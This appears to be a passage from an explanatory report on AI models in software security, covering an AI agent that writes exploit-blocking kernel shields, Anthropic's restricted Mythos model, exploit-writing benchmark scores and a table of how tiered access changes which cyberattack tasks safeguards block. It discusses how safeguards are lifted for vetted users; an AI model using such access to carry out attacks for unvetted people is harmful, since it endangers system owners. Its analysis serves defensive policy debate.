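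VulnCheck noticed the exploited OpenEMR flaws because it was looking for exploitation, but none of them appeared in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Counts of exploited flaws, including those that Mosk relies on, therefore depend on where somebody has placed a decoy or investigated a break-in. In August, Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws had not increased over the previous year, although the number of published flaws had. That is encouraging, but his comparison has the same limitation.

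If attackers need only a day to exploit a flaw but a patch takes weeks, defenders need a way to block attacks in the meantime. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026) describes Shirudo, a free tool for Linux computers that OpenAI and Cisco released on 24 November. An AI agent reproduces an attack on a known flaw and writes a shield, a small program that runs in the core of the operating system and blocks the dangerous behaviour. The agent then checks that the shield stops the attack and that the service still works. The operator can first set the shield to observe without blocking. Once the operator approves it, the shield starts blocking without a restart, and it is removed when the real patch arrives.

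In a controlled experiment, a shield written by OpenAI's Codex agent stopped an attack on a recent flaw called Java4Shell. One success doesn't show how often shields work. Shields probably share the weaknesses of AI-written patches, so one may stop the attack the agent tested but miss a variant, or block legitimate requests that nobody tried. Attackers who obtain a copy of a shield could also use it to find the unpatched flaw. A shield is easier to remove than a bad patch, but it won't help with many embedded devices, which don't run Linux or lack the capacity for such a tool.

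### The argument over restricted access

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos because no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. In June, it expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, possibly without any safeguards. Defenders would therefore have limited time to find and repair the worst flaws before then.

The argument depends on Mythos being clearly better than what attackers could already use. Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a related skill, writing working attacks on known flaws. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. This supports Anthropic's view that the model is dangerous, but doesn't directly refute Schneier's claim, because attacking a known flaw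 is a different task from finding an unknown one.

A head start is also worth little if defenders use it to find flaws that they don't repair. Five months after the June announcement, more than 4,000 reported open-source flaws still had no known patch. Anthropic's support has consisted mainly of usage credits, which help to find flaws and draft patches, but many projects lack people to check the results. Paying experienced developers to work on the most important projects would probably improve security more than another round of scanning.

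Restricting access also creates inequality between defenders. One company decided which firms could protect themselves first, and those firms' smaller competitors had to wait. Independent researchers got no access, although they had found many of the earlier flaws in the same products. Mosk compares the exclusion of Chinese and Russian firms to an export control imposed by a private company.

The exclusion also affects people outside those countries. Attackers link hacked routers and cameras, including many Chinese ones, into networks that they use against others, so fixing these devices would benefit everyone. But a firm with access to Mythos could use it to look for flaws in other companies' products, and under China's disclosure rules a ministry learns of flaws in Chinese products within days. Anthropic could instead scan widely used Chinese products itself and report the flaws without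 handing over the model, though the disclosure rules would still apply.

The three levels of access introduced in October are more flexible. The lowest level is for defensive work such as analysing vulnerabilities, the next also allows authorised test attacks, and the highest is for a few organisations that test safety systems. Anthropic measured how its safeguards handled 50 cyberattack tasks given to the model Claude Opus 5.5.

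| Access | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|
| No special access | 50 |
| Defensive work | 46 |
| Authorised test attacks | 0 |

At the access level that permits test attacks, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as with no safeguards. Protection at that level therefore depends almost entirely on vetting users and keeping their accounts secure. The test also does not measure how often the safeguards block someone who is only trying to understand and repair a flaw, an error that matters more to most defenders than failing to block an attack.
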